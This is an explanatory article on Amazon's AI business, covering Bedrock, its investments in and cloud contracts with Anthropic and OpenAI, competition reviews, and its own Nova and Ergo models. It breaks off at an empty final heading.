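# Amazon's AI strategy: selling many models, backing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and building its own

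## 2023 and 2024: selling other companies' models and investing in Anthropic

Amazon, the American retailer and cloud computing company, sells access to more than a hundred AI models, many of them from other developers, through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also owns stakes in two rival developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It rents data-centre capacity to both and supplies them with Trainium, its own line of AI chips. Amazon builds its own models too: Titan from 2023, Nova from December 2024, and Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. This is a form of hedging, since Amazon should earn something whichever developer does best. The contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI grew very large in 2025 and 2026, but the approach dates from 2023, when Amazon started selling other companies' models and then invested in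 Anthropic, one of the suppliers.

### How Bedrock works

AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. In the launch post, AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian named four suppliers. AI21 Labs and Anthropic provided text models, Stability AI image models, and Amazon two Titan models, one that writes text and one that turns text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. A few customers tried the service in a preview before AWS opened it to everyone later that year. By April 2024, Bedrock also offered models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere.

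Suppose a bank wants to summarize the complaints it receives. It first chooses a model. Its software then sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to call another. The request contains the model's identifier, the instruction and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. AWS runs the model on its own servers and returns the answer, so the bank has, according to AWS (2023), no infrastructure to manage. AWS counts the tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) in the input and output, and adds the charge to the bank's ordinary AWS bill.

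The bank can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. Sivasubramanian wrote that as few as 20 labelled examples would be enough. Bedrock trains a separate copy of the model that only the bank can access.

Microsoft and Google sell very similar services. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency, describes all three companies' services and calls them "model-as-a-service". Developers often use them to add AI to a product without training a model. For example, the delivery company DoorDash used Bedrock for the models behind its voice assistant.

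Amazon's earnings from a request depend on whose model the customer picks. Amazon keeps the whole price of a Titan request, which has to cover the servers and the cost of training the model. It shares the price of a Claude request with Anthropic, on terms that come from press reports rather than from either company. Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, quotes the news site The Information as reporting that Anthropic pays AWS for the computing and then hands over half of the remaining gross profit. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock and the computing costs Anthropic $60 (an invented figure), Amazon receives that $60 plus half of the remaining $40, for a total of $80, from which it still has to pay for running the servers.

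In 2024 the profit share came to almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's total payments to its cloud partners that year at about $1.3 million. Anthropic expected those payments to reach $1.9 billion in 2026, but during the period of its first investments, Amazon gained from Claude mainly by renting out servers and, presumably, by attracting customers who bought other AWS services too.

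### Who answers for safety

Anthropic, Amazon and the customer share responsibility for Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic trains the model, which largely determines what it will refuse to do, and writes the policy on acceptable uses. Amazon runs the servers, holds the customer's account, limits how much each customer may use, and is best placed to detect abuse and cut someone off. The customer decides what its application does and who can reach it, and can use Amazon's Guardrails tool to restrict the questions the application will answer. Amazon also has the developer's responsibilities for its own Titan models, which AWS said at the launch were built to reject inappropriate requests and filter their own output.

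If a customer uses Bedrock to ask Claude for a batch of fraudulent emails, Anthropic's training may be enough to make the model refuse. If it isn't, Anthropic can forbid the use in its policy, but only Amazon can close the account, because the account is with Amazon's service. AWS also promises customers that their data stays encrypted and inside their own private network, which a hospital needs before it sends patient records anywhere. Because of that promise, the model's developer can probably see less of the misuse than it could through its own API.

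Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Amazon and Anthropic coordinate. When Amazon announced the partnership in September 2023, it cited the voluntary safety commitments that both companies had backed at the White House that July, but it did not say which company would act on misuse.

Amazon's control over access to Claude has caused commercial friction with customers and with Anthropic. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *AWS Faces Backlash Over Limits on Anthropic’s AI* that customers complained of arbitrary limits on their use of Claude through Bedrock and of missing features. Amazon replied, in a statement published by The Decoder, that such limits are standard in the industry and ensure "fair access" at a time of unprecedented demand. According to The Information, Anthropic, which relies on Amazon to deliver Claude through Bedrock, was unhappy that Bedrock's engineers were slow to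 add new Claude features. Amazon's engineers could customise Claude only within limits.

### What it takes to switch models

Amazon presents the choice of models as a protection for customers, who don't have to commit to one developer. How much it protects them depends on how hard it is to switch models. For example, an insurer whose assistant answers policyholders' questions with Claude on Bedrock might want to try one of Meta's Llama models because it is cheaper.

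Part of the change is easy. If the insurer's software uses Bedrock's common request format, an engineer can send its questions to Llama instead of Claude by replacing one model identifier with the other. The insurer keeps the same AWS contract, billing arrangement, access permissions and stored documents. Without Bedrock, it might have had to negotiate with a new supplier and put that supplier through a security review.

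The rest of the work has to do with how the new model behaves:

- **Prompts.** The insurer's staff wrote their instructions by trial and error against Claude. Llama may read the same words differently, for instance by giving longer answers or by ignoring a rule about when to refer someone to a human.
- **Tests.** The insurer has to run its set of past questions again and check the answers, because a good record with one model is no evidence about another.
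- **Tool connections.** The assistant looks up policies in a database. Models differ in how reliably they call such tools and fill in the right fields, and a model that gets a policy number wrong can do real damage.
- **Fine-tuning.** If the insurer trained a private copy of Claude, that copy is of no use for Llama. It can reuse its examples, but it must train and test a new copy, provided that the new model allows fine-tuning at all.

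Bedrock therefore removes the administrative work of switching but leaves most of the engineering work. That work can't be prohibitive, since companies do switch. In November 2024 Amazon named twelve companies, including the security firm HackerOne, that had recently moved AI work to AWS from other leading model providers. Amazon chose which companies to name and didn't say how much the moves cost.

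The insurer can leave Anthropic more easily than before, but the account, permissions, and request format that made the move easy belong to AWS. Leaving AWS would mean redoing those as well. The November 2024 agreement gave AWS customers another reason to stay by letting them fine-tune each new Claude model for a period before anyone else could. A company that did so had its private copy of the model on Bedrock.

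### Why Amazon chose to sell many models

Amazon's executives gave a consistent argument for this policy. At the launch in April 2023, Sivasubramanian wrote that several companies had good models with different strengths, the technology was changing fast, and new designs would keep arriving. A customer who committed to one model would soon want another. Amazon emphasised "security, choice, and performance" when it opened Bedrock to all customers.

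Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made the fullest case for offering many models in his April 2024 letter to shareholders. He divided the business into three layers: chips and tools for those who build models, Bedrock for those who use existing ones, and finished applications. "Customers don't want only one model", he wrote. He said companies had learned that an application takes a lot of trial and error before it is good enough, fast enough and cheap enough to put into service, and that different applications call for models of different sizes. They wanted a place where such experiments were easy. As evidence, he cited Bedrock's tens of thousands of active customers within a few months. The policy also fits Amazon's history, since Jassy recalled in the same letter that the company had widened its selection years before by letting outside sellers list goods beside its own.

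A competing explanation is that Amazon sold other companies' models because it had no leading model of its own. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, which had trained GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, on Microsoft's cloud. GeekWire's *What about Amazon?* set Jassy's earlier shareholder letter, from April 2023, against that background. In the letter, Jassy assured shareholders that Amazon had been working on its own large language models "for a while now". In September 2023, the headline of Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* described Amazon as playing "catch-up".

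Jassy's 2024 letter lends some support to this. He called Anthropic's Claude 3 "the best performing large language model in the world", but listed Titan last among the models on Bedrock, without comparable praise. The omission is telling because he used superlatives for Amazon's own products elsewhere in the letter. Microsoft also offered a choice of models, reporting nearly 1,700 in its catalogue by mid-2024, but it had privileged access to OpenAI's models as well, and Amazon had no comparable attraction.

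Both readings are probably true. Amazon had good reason to sell other companies' models because it lacked a leading one of its own, and its customers may also have wanted several. The readings differ only on what Amazon would do if it had a leading model, which nobody could observe in 2023 and 2024.

### The Anthropic investments

On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. In return, Anthropic chose AWS as its primary cloud provider and planned to run most of its work there. It agreed to train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, another Amazon chip for running models, and to help develop later versions of both chips. It also made a long-term commitment to offer future models on Bedrock, and Amazon's engineers could build Claude into Amazon's products.

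Before the deal, Amazon was the only one of the three large cloud companies without a big investment in a model developer. Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, a US non-profit, called the deal a break from offering a range of outside models in comments that the institute published. That description fits Amazon's investment, which was concentrated on one supplier, but it fits the catalogue less well, since Bedrock kept adding models from Anthropic's competitors.

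Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Both investments were convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case shares without votes. These details come from *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which also found that the cloud, chip and model terms were non-exclusive. Anthropic could buy computing elsewhere, and it also sold Claude through Google's cloud. Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports.

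In November 2024 Amazon promised another $4 billion, and AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic said this brought Amazon's total investment to $8 billion and that Amazon remained a minority investor.

Anthropic was due to spend some of this money on AWS. According to press reports cited by the FTC staff, its 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion there over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. The staff call this "circular spending". Amazon gives Anthropic cash in return for a claim on shares, and Anthropic then spends an equal sum on AWS, which records it as revenue. AWS has to buy chips and electricity to provide the service, so that revenue isn't all profit. Still, Amazon's risk is smaller than the size of its investment suggests. One cloud company in the FTC's study, which the staff did not name, noted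 internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

### What the competition authorities found

Amazon had no votes and so could not direct Anthropic, but the CMA found that it was entitled to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. The CMA removed the details from the published text at the companies' request.

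The CMA examined whether the partnership amounted to a merger that it could investigate. Under UK law, two companies can count as merging when one gains "material influence" over the other's policy, even without voting control. The CMA stated that advisory rights and dependence on a supplier of computing could in principle contribute to such influence. But to investigate, it also needed either Anthropic's UK turnover to exceed £70 million or the two companies to have a combined share of at least 25% in the UK supply of some good or service. On 27 September 2024, it decided that the partnership met neither condition and closed the case without ruling on influence.

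Amazon had consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic. In a statement in Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*, it welcomed the CMA's acknowledgement that it lacked jurisdiction and said that the investment helped competition. The CMA did lack jurisdiction, but its decision doesn't prove that Amazon has no influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic was too small in Britain for the question to matter. The decision also came before Amazon invested its second $4 billion. In November 2024 the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) likewise found that Google's partnership did not qualify for investigation.

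The FTC had stronger powers to find out what was in the contracts, and in January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents. Its staff reported a year later. They withheld many names to protect trade secrets, so most of their findings apply to "at least one" partnership and may or may not describe Amazon's. They found that cloud companies could receive a share of revenue, early notice of important decisions, confidential financial figures and access to model development methods. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. That company could equally be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the description supports the rival reading of Amazon's strategy only if it was Amazon.

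The staff were more specific about Amazon when they discussed chips. Software written for Trainium and Inferentia doesn't run on other companies' chips, and customers can get Amazon's chips only through AWS. A developer that builds its training around them would have to rewrite software as well as move its data to leave. Such moves can be slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. Much like the insurer on Bedrock, Anthropic was allowed to leave under its contract, but the engineering work required made leaving difficult.

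The staff went on to list possible harms to competition. For example, cloud companies might favour their partners when computing capacity is scarce, or use what they learn from partners to build competing models. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) objected to that section, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. It advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The staff had themselves written that analysing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their work. Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, nevertheless voted to publish the report because he thought the public deserved to know how the partnerships operate.

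## 2025 and 2026: large contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of 2024 Amazon had promised Anthropic $8 billion and had announced no deal with OpenAI. But Amazon and OpenAI had been talking for some time. GeekWire found that later filings mention a nondisclosure agreement the two companies signed in May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. By the end of July 2026 Amazon had paid OpenAI $50 billion and Anthropic $18 billion, and the two developers had promised to spend a combined total of about $248 billion on AWS.

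### Project Rainier

The expansion began with Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon calls it one of the largest AI clusters in the world. A cluster is a large number of chips networked to work on one job. During training, the chips split the calculation and constantly exchange partial results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, a figure that may include chips outside Rainier. That was a large share of Amazon's output. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported adding more than 2.1 million AI chips of all makes in twelve months, more than half of them Trainium. Amazon's chip business therefore depended heavily on one customer, which had agreed to use the chips as part of an investment deal. Rainier showed that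 a leading developer could train on Trainium, but it was weaker evidence that a developer not bound by such a deal would choose to.

### OpenAI's contract for Nvidia chips

In its first large contract with AWS, on 3 November 2025, OpenAI committed to spend $38 billion over seven years on capacity built around Nvidia's processors, not Trainium. OpenAI (2025) expected to get hundreds of thousands of these processors, all in place before the end of 2026, and to use them to run ChatGPT and train new models.

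Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had hindered such a deal. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before buying it elsewhere. OpenAI also couldn't develop products jointly with other companies. Microsoft gave up the right and relaxed the ban in October 2025, when the two companies restructured their partnership. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That is more than six times the value of the AWS contract signed a few days later.

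### The $50 billion investment

On 27 February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced a much larger deal, in which Amazon would invest $50 billion and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract. OpenAI also agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Data centres are measured by the power they draw, and 1 gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. The commitment covers Trainium3 and Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. The deal gave Amazon a second leading developer as a customer for its chips, although OpenAI's use of them only begins to build up in 2027.

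AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon to use alongside Nova in its consumer products.

The investment was part of a $110 billion funding round in which SoftBank and Nvidia put in $30 billion each. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Amazon's $50 billion should have bought a little under 6% of the company.

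Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy any part of the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy all of them once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The obligation would lapse if neither happened by the end of 2028.

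Amazon blacked out the milestones in the published contract. The Information reported in February that the conditions might include a stock market listing or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that functions at a human level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that this contract had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, so the contract could still make a payment due at that point.

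Amazon has paid the full $50 billion anyway. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, drawing on Amazon's filing of 31 July, lists $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public by then, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. The payments don't show that OpenAI met the milestones, because Amazon was free to buy early. The $13.7 billion payment was probably voluntary, because meeting the milestones would have obliged Amazon to buy every remaining share within five business days, and it bought fewer than half of them that quarter. The final $21.3 billion could have been voluntary or compulsory.

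Amazon gave up some protection by paying the rest of the investment, because any unpaid part would have lapsed if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI had ended.

### The end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Even after February, AWS could not simply add OpenAI's main models to Bedrock, because Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host "stateless" access to them. The bank's request in the earlier description of Bedrock is stateless: the exchange ends once the model returns its summary. If the bank wants the model to consider last week's complaints too, it has to send them again. Nearly all of what Bedrock sold was stateless.

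OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an exception. Bedrock had offered them since earlier in 2025, and by November thousands of customers were using them there, according to OpenAI. But the models behind OpenAI's $730 billion valuation were available from only one large cloud.

Amazon and OpenAI planned to get around this with what they called a Stateful Runtime Environment, which would run on Bedrock. A runtime is the software in which a program runs, and a stateful one keeps a record between requests. For example, an agent handling an insurance claim could ask the policyholder for two documents on Monday and still have a record on Thursday of which one was missing. It would also keep its permissions and its connections to the insurer's databases. This is useful in itself, since an agent that loses all its information after each step can't do much. The environment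 also fell outside the category that Microsoft had reserved.

Microsoft was relaxed about the plan in public, describing such collaborations as "always contemplated under our agreements" in a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the deal. It also stood to gain, because its share of OpenAI's revenue included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. Microsoft nevertheless objected to the runtime. A stateful agent still works by sending a model one prompt after another. If AWS could host those calls because it had wrapped them in a service with a memory, Microsoft's exclusive right would have covered very little of what customers were starting to buy.

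Microsoft and OpenAI resolved the dispute on 27 April 2026 by amending their agreement to end the exclusivity. The next day AWS announced OpenAI's models on Bedrock, along with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a service called Managed Agents, in which AWS hosts the agents that customers build. Amazon no longer had to rely on the distinction between stateless and stateful services.

This filled the largest gap in Amazon's selection of models. For three years, companies that wanted OpenAI's best models from a large cloud provider had a reason to go to Microsoft. Now an insurer with an AWS account, for example, could compare them with Claude under the same contract, though it would still have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests.

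### Anthropic's agreement of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, a week before OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock, Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested.

Anthropic badly needed the computing capacity. Its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it admitted that growing consumer use had made Claude less reliable at peak hours. The week before, OpenAI had claimed that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough capacity. The new agreement was supposed to bring meaningful relief within three months and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year, with the rest of the 5 gigawatts coming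 later.

GeekWire described the additional $20 billion as tied to "commercial milestones". According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC, Amazon has to meet these milestones. Anthropic could draw nothing at the start. Each time Amazon delivers an agreed amount of computing capacity, part of the money becomes available, and Anthropic decides whether to take it. In return, Amazon gets notes that can convert into shares, or ordinary shares if Anthropic has already listed. The facility expires 30 months after a listing.

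Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion of the $20 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and it seems to have used it within weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon made two investments of $5 billion in the second quarter, bringing its total to $18 billion and leaving $15 billion in the facility. The April shares valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the next round valued it at $965 billion.

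Amazon still has no voting rights in Anthropic. Anthropic's planned listing keeps a separate class of non-voting shares, mainly for what its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), calls "strategic business partners". The contracts published with the prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Under the agreement, AWS customers were also to get the full Claude Platform, Anthropic's own developer tools, through their AWS account and bill. That should help with the complaint that new Claude features were slow to reach Bedrock. In December 2026 Amazon and Anthropic extended their arrangement to customers' own data centres, which may attract organisations that are unwilling or forbidden to send sensitive data to an outside cloud.

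### The two partners compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Amazon | $50 billion, all paid by 31 July 2026 | $18 billion paid by 30 June 2026, and up to $15 billion more |
| Spending promised to AWS | $138 billion ($38 billion over seven years and $100 billion over eight) | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Power | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium, plus the Nvidia capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts |
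| Chips | Nvidia GB200 and GB300, then Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Trainium2 to Trainium4, and Amazon's Graviton processors |
| Exclusive rights | AWS is the only outside cloud that distributes Frontier | None over sales of Claude, but AWS is Anthropic's primary cloud and training provider |

The $110 billion figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus and is more precise than the "more than $100 billion" given in April. Both contracts also contain obligations about how well Amazon's chips perform. Amazon mentions these in its quarterly report without explaining them, but they presumably mean that it bears some of the cost if Trainium underperforms.

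### Whether Amazon is paying for its own sales

These deals repeat, on a far larger scale, the "circular spending" that FTC staff saw in Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. Neowin's *OpenAI signs a $50 billion deal with Amazon* reports that Amazon is putting $50 billion into OpenAI, which has promised $100 billion back. If Amazon is supplying the money its customers spend on its cloud, the contracts are poor evidence of real demand.

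Amazon's investments can cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend on AWS. OpenAI has promised $138 billion in all. Even if it spends all of Amazon's $50 billion on AWS, it will have to find $88 billion elsewhere, so Amazon's money can cover at most 36% of the bill. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion. Amazon has paid it $18 billion so far and has offered up to $33 billion in total, which would cover at most 30% and leave Anthropic to find at least $77 billion. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic reportedly promised to spend exactly as much on AWS as Amazon was investing.

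The timing is less reassuring, because Amazon paid OpenAI the full $50 billion within about five months of signing, while OpenAI's two spending commitments run for seven and eight years. If OpenAI spent evenly, the commitments would come to about $18 billion a year, and Amazon's money would cover the first two years and nine months. Anthropic's minimum averages $11 billion a year, so the $25 billion that Amazon offered in April would cover a little over two years. Amazon could therefore in principle be funding all of both developers' minimum spending in the early years, though not most of it over the life of the contracts.

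Whether it needs to depends on the developers' other income. Anthropic's is now large. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is more than Anthropic's average minimum payment to Amazon for a whole year. Anthropic has to make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum, and it can't cancel unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract. But Amazon is only one of many suppliers it has to pay. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for now. OpenAI was still private when Amazon finished paying, and outsiders had no comparable prospectus to judge it by.

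Amazon also gets shares for its money, which it wouldn't if it had given OpenAI a $50 billion discount. It can hope to recover the investment by selling them, in addition to any profit from the cloud contracts. Investing has worked very well with Anthropic so far. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its stake, which had cost $8 billion, at about $74 billion. If the OpenAI shares became worthless, AWS would recover the $50 billion only if OpenAI kept paying and AWS kept 36 cents of every dollar OpenAI had promised it, after paying for chips, buildings and electricity.

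If businesses want much less AI than OpenAI and Anthropic expect, Amazon's stakes in both companies would probably lose value at the same time as the companies struggled to pay AWS. Tom's Hardware describes Amazon as positioned to supply the industry whichever organisation's models last, and holding both stakes does protect it if one developer overtakes the other. The stakes give it little protection against a slump that hits both. Amazon would also have spent heavily on data centres by then, as it planned about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone.

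The objection is partly right. Amazon's investments make its early sales to OpenAI and Anthropic look more independent than they are. But the investments are too small to explain the contracts as a whole, and at least Anthropic has enough revenue from its own customers to meet its minimum payments to AWS.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic spread their own risks

The developers have been just as careful not to depend on Amazon. Anthropic has signed for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, of which Amazon's $110.0 billion is about 12%. Google is due at least $121.3 billion over a shorter period, about $16.5 billion a year by Sean's calculation, compared with Amazon's $11.0 billion. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description of AWS as its primary cloud provider, but these figures are minimums, and Anthropic may well spend more than that with Amazon. Microsoft, which has agreed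 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, is due another $44.9 billion.

Several of these suppliers also finance Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent for chips, normally at 9% interest. Anthropic receives no cash from this deal, so it is more clearly a way for Broadcom to finance its own sales than Amazon's investment is for Amazon. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue.

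OpenAI's $138 billion commitment to AWS is also much smaller than the $250 billion it promised Microsoft in October 2025. At the time of the February deal, OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, still ran on Azure, so a company that bought Frontier through AWS would be using a product that Microsoft hosted.

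## December 2024 to December 2026: Amazon's own models, from Nova to Ergo

While Amazon was signing these contracts, it was also trying to build models that could compete with its partners'. Amazon keeps all the revenue from its own models, whereas it has to share the revenue from Claude. An in-house model can also make Amazon's products cheaper to run, because the company pays only for the computing. It presumably helps in negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI too, provided that customers would accept it as a substitute for Claude or GPT. It also gives Trainium work that doesn't depend on an outside developer. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can develop its models and chips together, and can even give a model away and still make money by running it.

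### Nova in 2024 and 2025

In 2023, Amazon launched Bedrock with Titan, its own family of fairly basic models for text, images and search. Nova was a more serious attempt, and its first models came out in December 2024. Micro handled only text, Lite and Pro also accepted images and video, Canvas generated images, and Reel generated short videos. Amazon promoted them largely on price, claiming that they cost at least 75% less than the best models of similar ability on Bedrock.

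The *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put OpenAI, Google and xAI in the lead and listed Amazon among five developers that had recently joined the big American labs "near the frontier". That made ten developers near the frontier, so the description did little to set Amazon apart.

Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025 for the hardest tasks and for distillation, in which a smaller, cheaper model is trained on a large model's answers. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nova 2 family, which included Omni, a model that could produce images as well as text, and a preview of Nova 2 Pro, the new flagship. Users could set how much Nova 2 Pro reasoned before answering, and it could run Python code and search the web.

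*Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the results of Amazon's own tests of Nova 2 Pro. The model equalled or beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Amazon chose the tests, but the results still suggest that Nova 2 Pro was a respectable model at the end of 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced all three rivals.

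Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on AGI, played down such comparisons at the time. "None of these benchmarks are real", he told Heath, in *Amazons ai benchmarks dont matter*. Prasad argued that a fair test would require every developer to use the same training data, with the test questions completely excluded. Heath noted that this view was convenient for Amazon, but Prasad could still be right, and the problem he described also matters for judging Ergo.

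### The models in Amazon's own products

Amazon has used other companies' models alongside its own, even in its own products. Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant introduced in February 2025, used both Nova and Claude and sent each request to whichever model seemed to suit it. Amazon is also due to use customised OpenAI models in its consumer products.

Amazon's coding tools have relied more on Anthropic. Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon launched in July 2025, started with Claude models. Programming was then one of the most profitable and most difficult uses of AI, so Amazon had a strong reason to use Nova if it had been good enough. A cheap model is often enough for a voice assistant that mostly sets timers and plays music, so Nova's low cost mattered more there.

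### The reorganisation

In December 2025 Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving AWS executive, in charge of a new organisation that combined Amazon's work on AI models, chips and quantum computing. Prasad was to leave at the end of the year. David Luan, who ran Amazon's agent research group, the AGI Lab, left in 2026. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that Amazon had started building a new "production line" for models about 11 months before Ergo's release. That would be around January 2026, just after DeSantis took over.

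In June 2026 DeSantis acknowledged to CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest ...", as Stan reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". Stan describes this as a hope of closing the gap within a year, but DeSantis's own words are more modest, since a company can be in that conversation without having the best model.

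The next month Amazon cut jobs in its AGI division. In a statement, it confirmed that it was "eliminating some roles" but did not say how many (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). A spokesperson said that large models remained "one of the most important things we're working on" and that the company was focusing more on what mattered most to customers.

Six days later, on 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun to wind down most of its main Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. The report relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). Existing customers could keep using the models, but Amazon would no longer prioritize developing them, an approach some employees called "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". *Amazon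 winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Amazon had already closed the AGI Lab.

The money and staff were to go to Frontier Model Research (FMR), a team led by Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon in 2024 from the robotics startup Covariant. According to the report, FMR would have a new flagship model ready for re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. That proved correct, which makes the report's other claims more credible. Amazon didn't name any Nova model in its statement about the job cuts, but the statement is consistent with the report.

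If the report is accurate, Amazon gave up on Omni less than eight months after announcing it. Even with Bedrock's wide selection, existing Nova customers risk having to switch models. A company that had fine-tuned Premier could keep using its private copy for the time being, but would eventually have to move to another model and do the prompt-writing and testing described earlier.

### How Ergo works

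Amazon released Ergo, a text model for programming and for agents that work through long tasks on their own, at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. It cannot read images or screenshots, so it does not replace the Nova models that made pictures and videos.

Ergo is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many smaller networks, called experts. A component called a router chooses which of them process each token. According to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo launch* (2026), Ergo has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, along with one that is always active. As a result, it uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or 5%, to produce each token. This makes Ergo far cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters every time.

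The design saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and so all 1.1 trillion parameters have to stay loaded. Companies can download Ergo for free, but they need data-centre hardware to run it. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors or eight of its B200s, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

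Most customers will therefore pay someone else to run it. On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. If a hypothetical agent read 500,000 tokens of code and test results and wrote 50,000 tokens to fix a software bug, the input would cost 50 cents and the output 15 cents, or 65 cents in total.

Ergo writes more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of models of similar ability. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second on a new system called Trainium3SR. The new system gets its speed by dividing the work between two chips. Trainium3 reads the prompt, largely in parallel. The second chip writes the answer one token at a time, and must fetch parameters from memory for each token. It has a lot of very fast memory on the chip itself, so it spends less time waiting for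 them. Amazon has released the system only as a limited preview and plans to run other companies' models on it too.

Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots, whose users can't read 2,200 tokens per second. An agent may write code, test it, read the errors and try again hundreds of times. If each round takes a fifth of the time, the agent can finish sooner or make more attempts.

### Why Amazon gave the weights away

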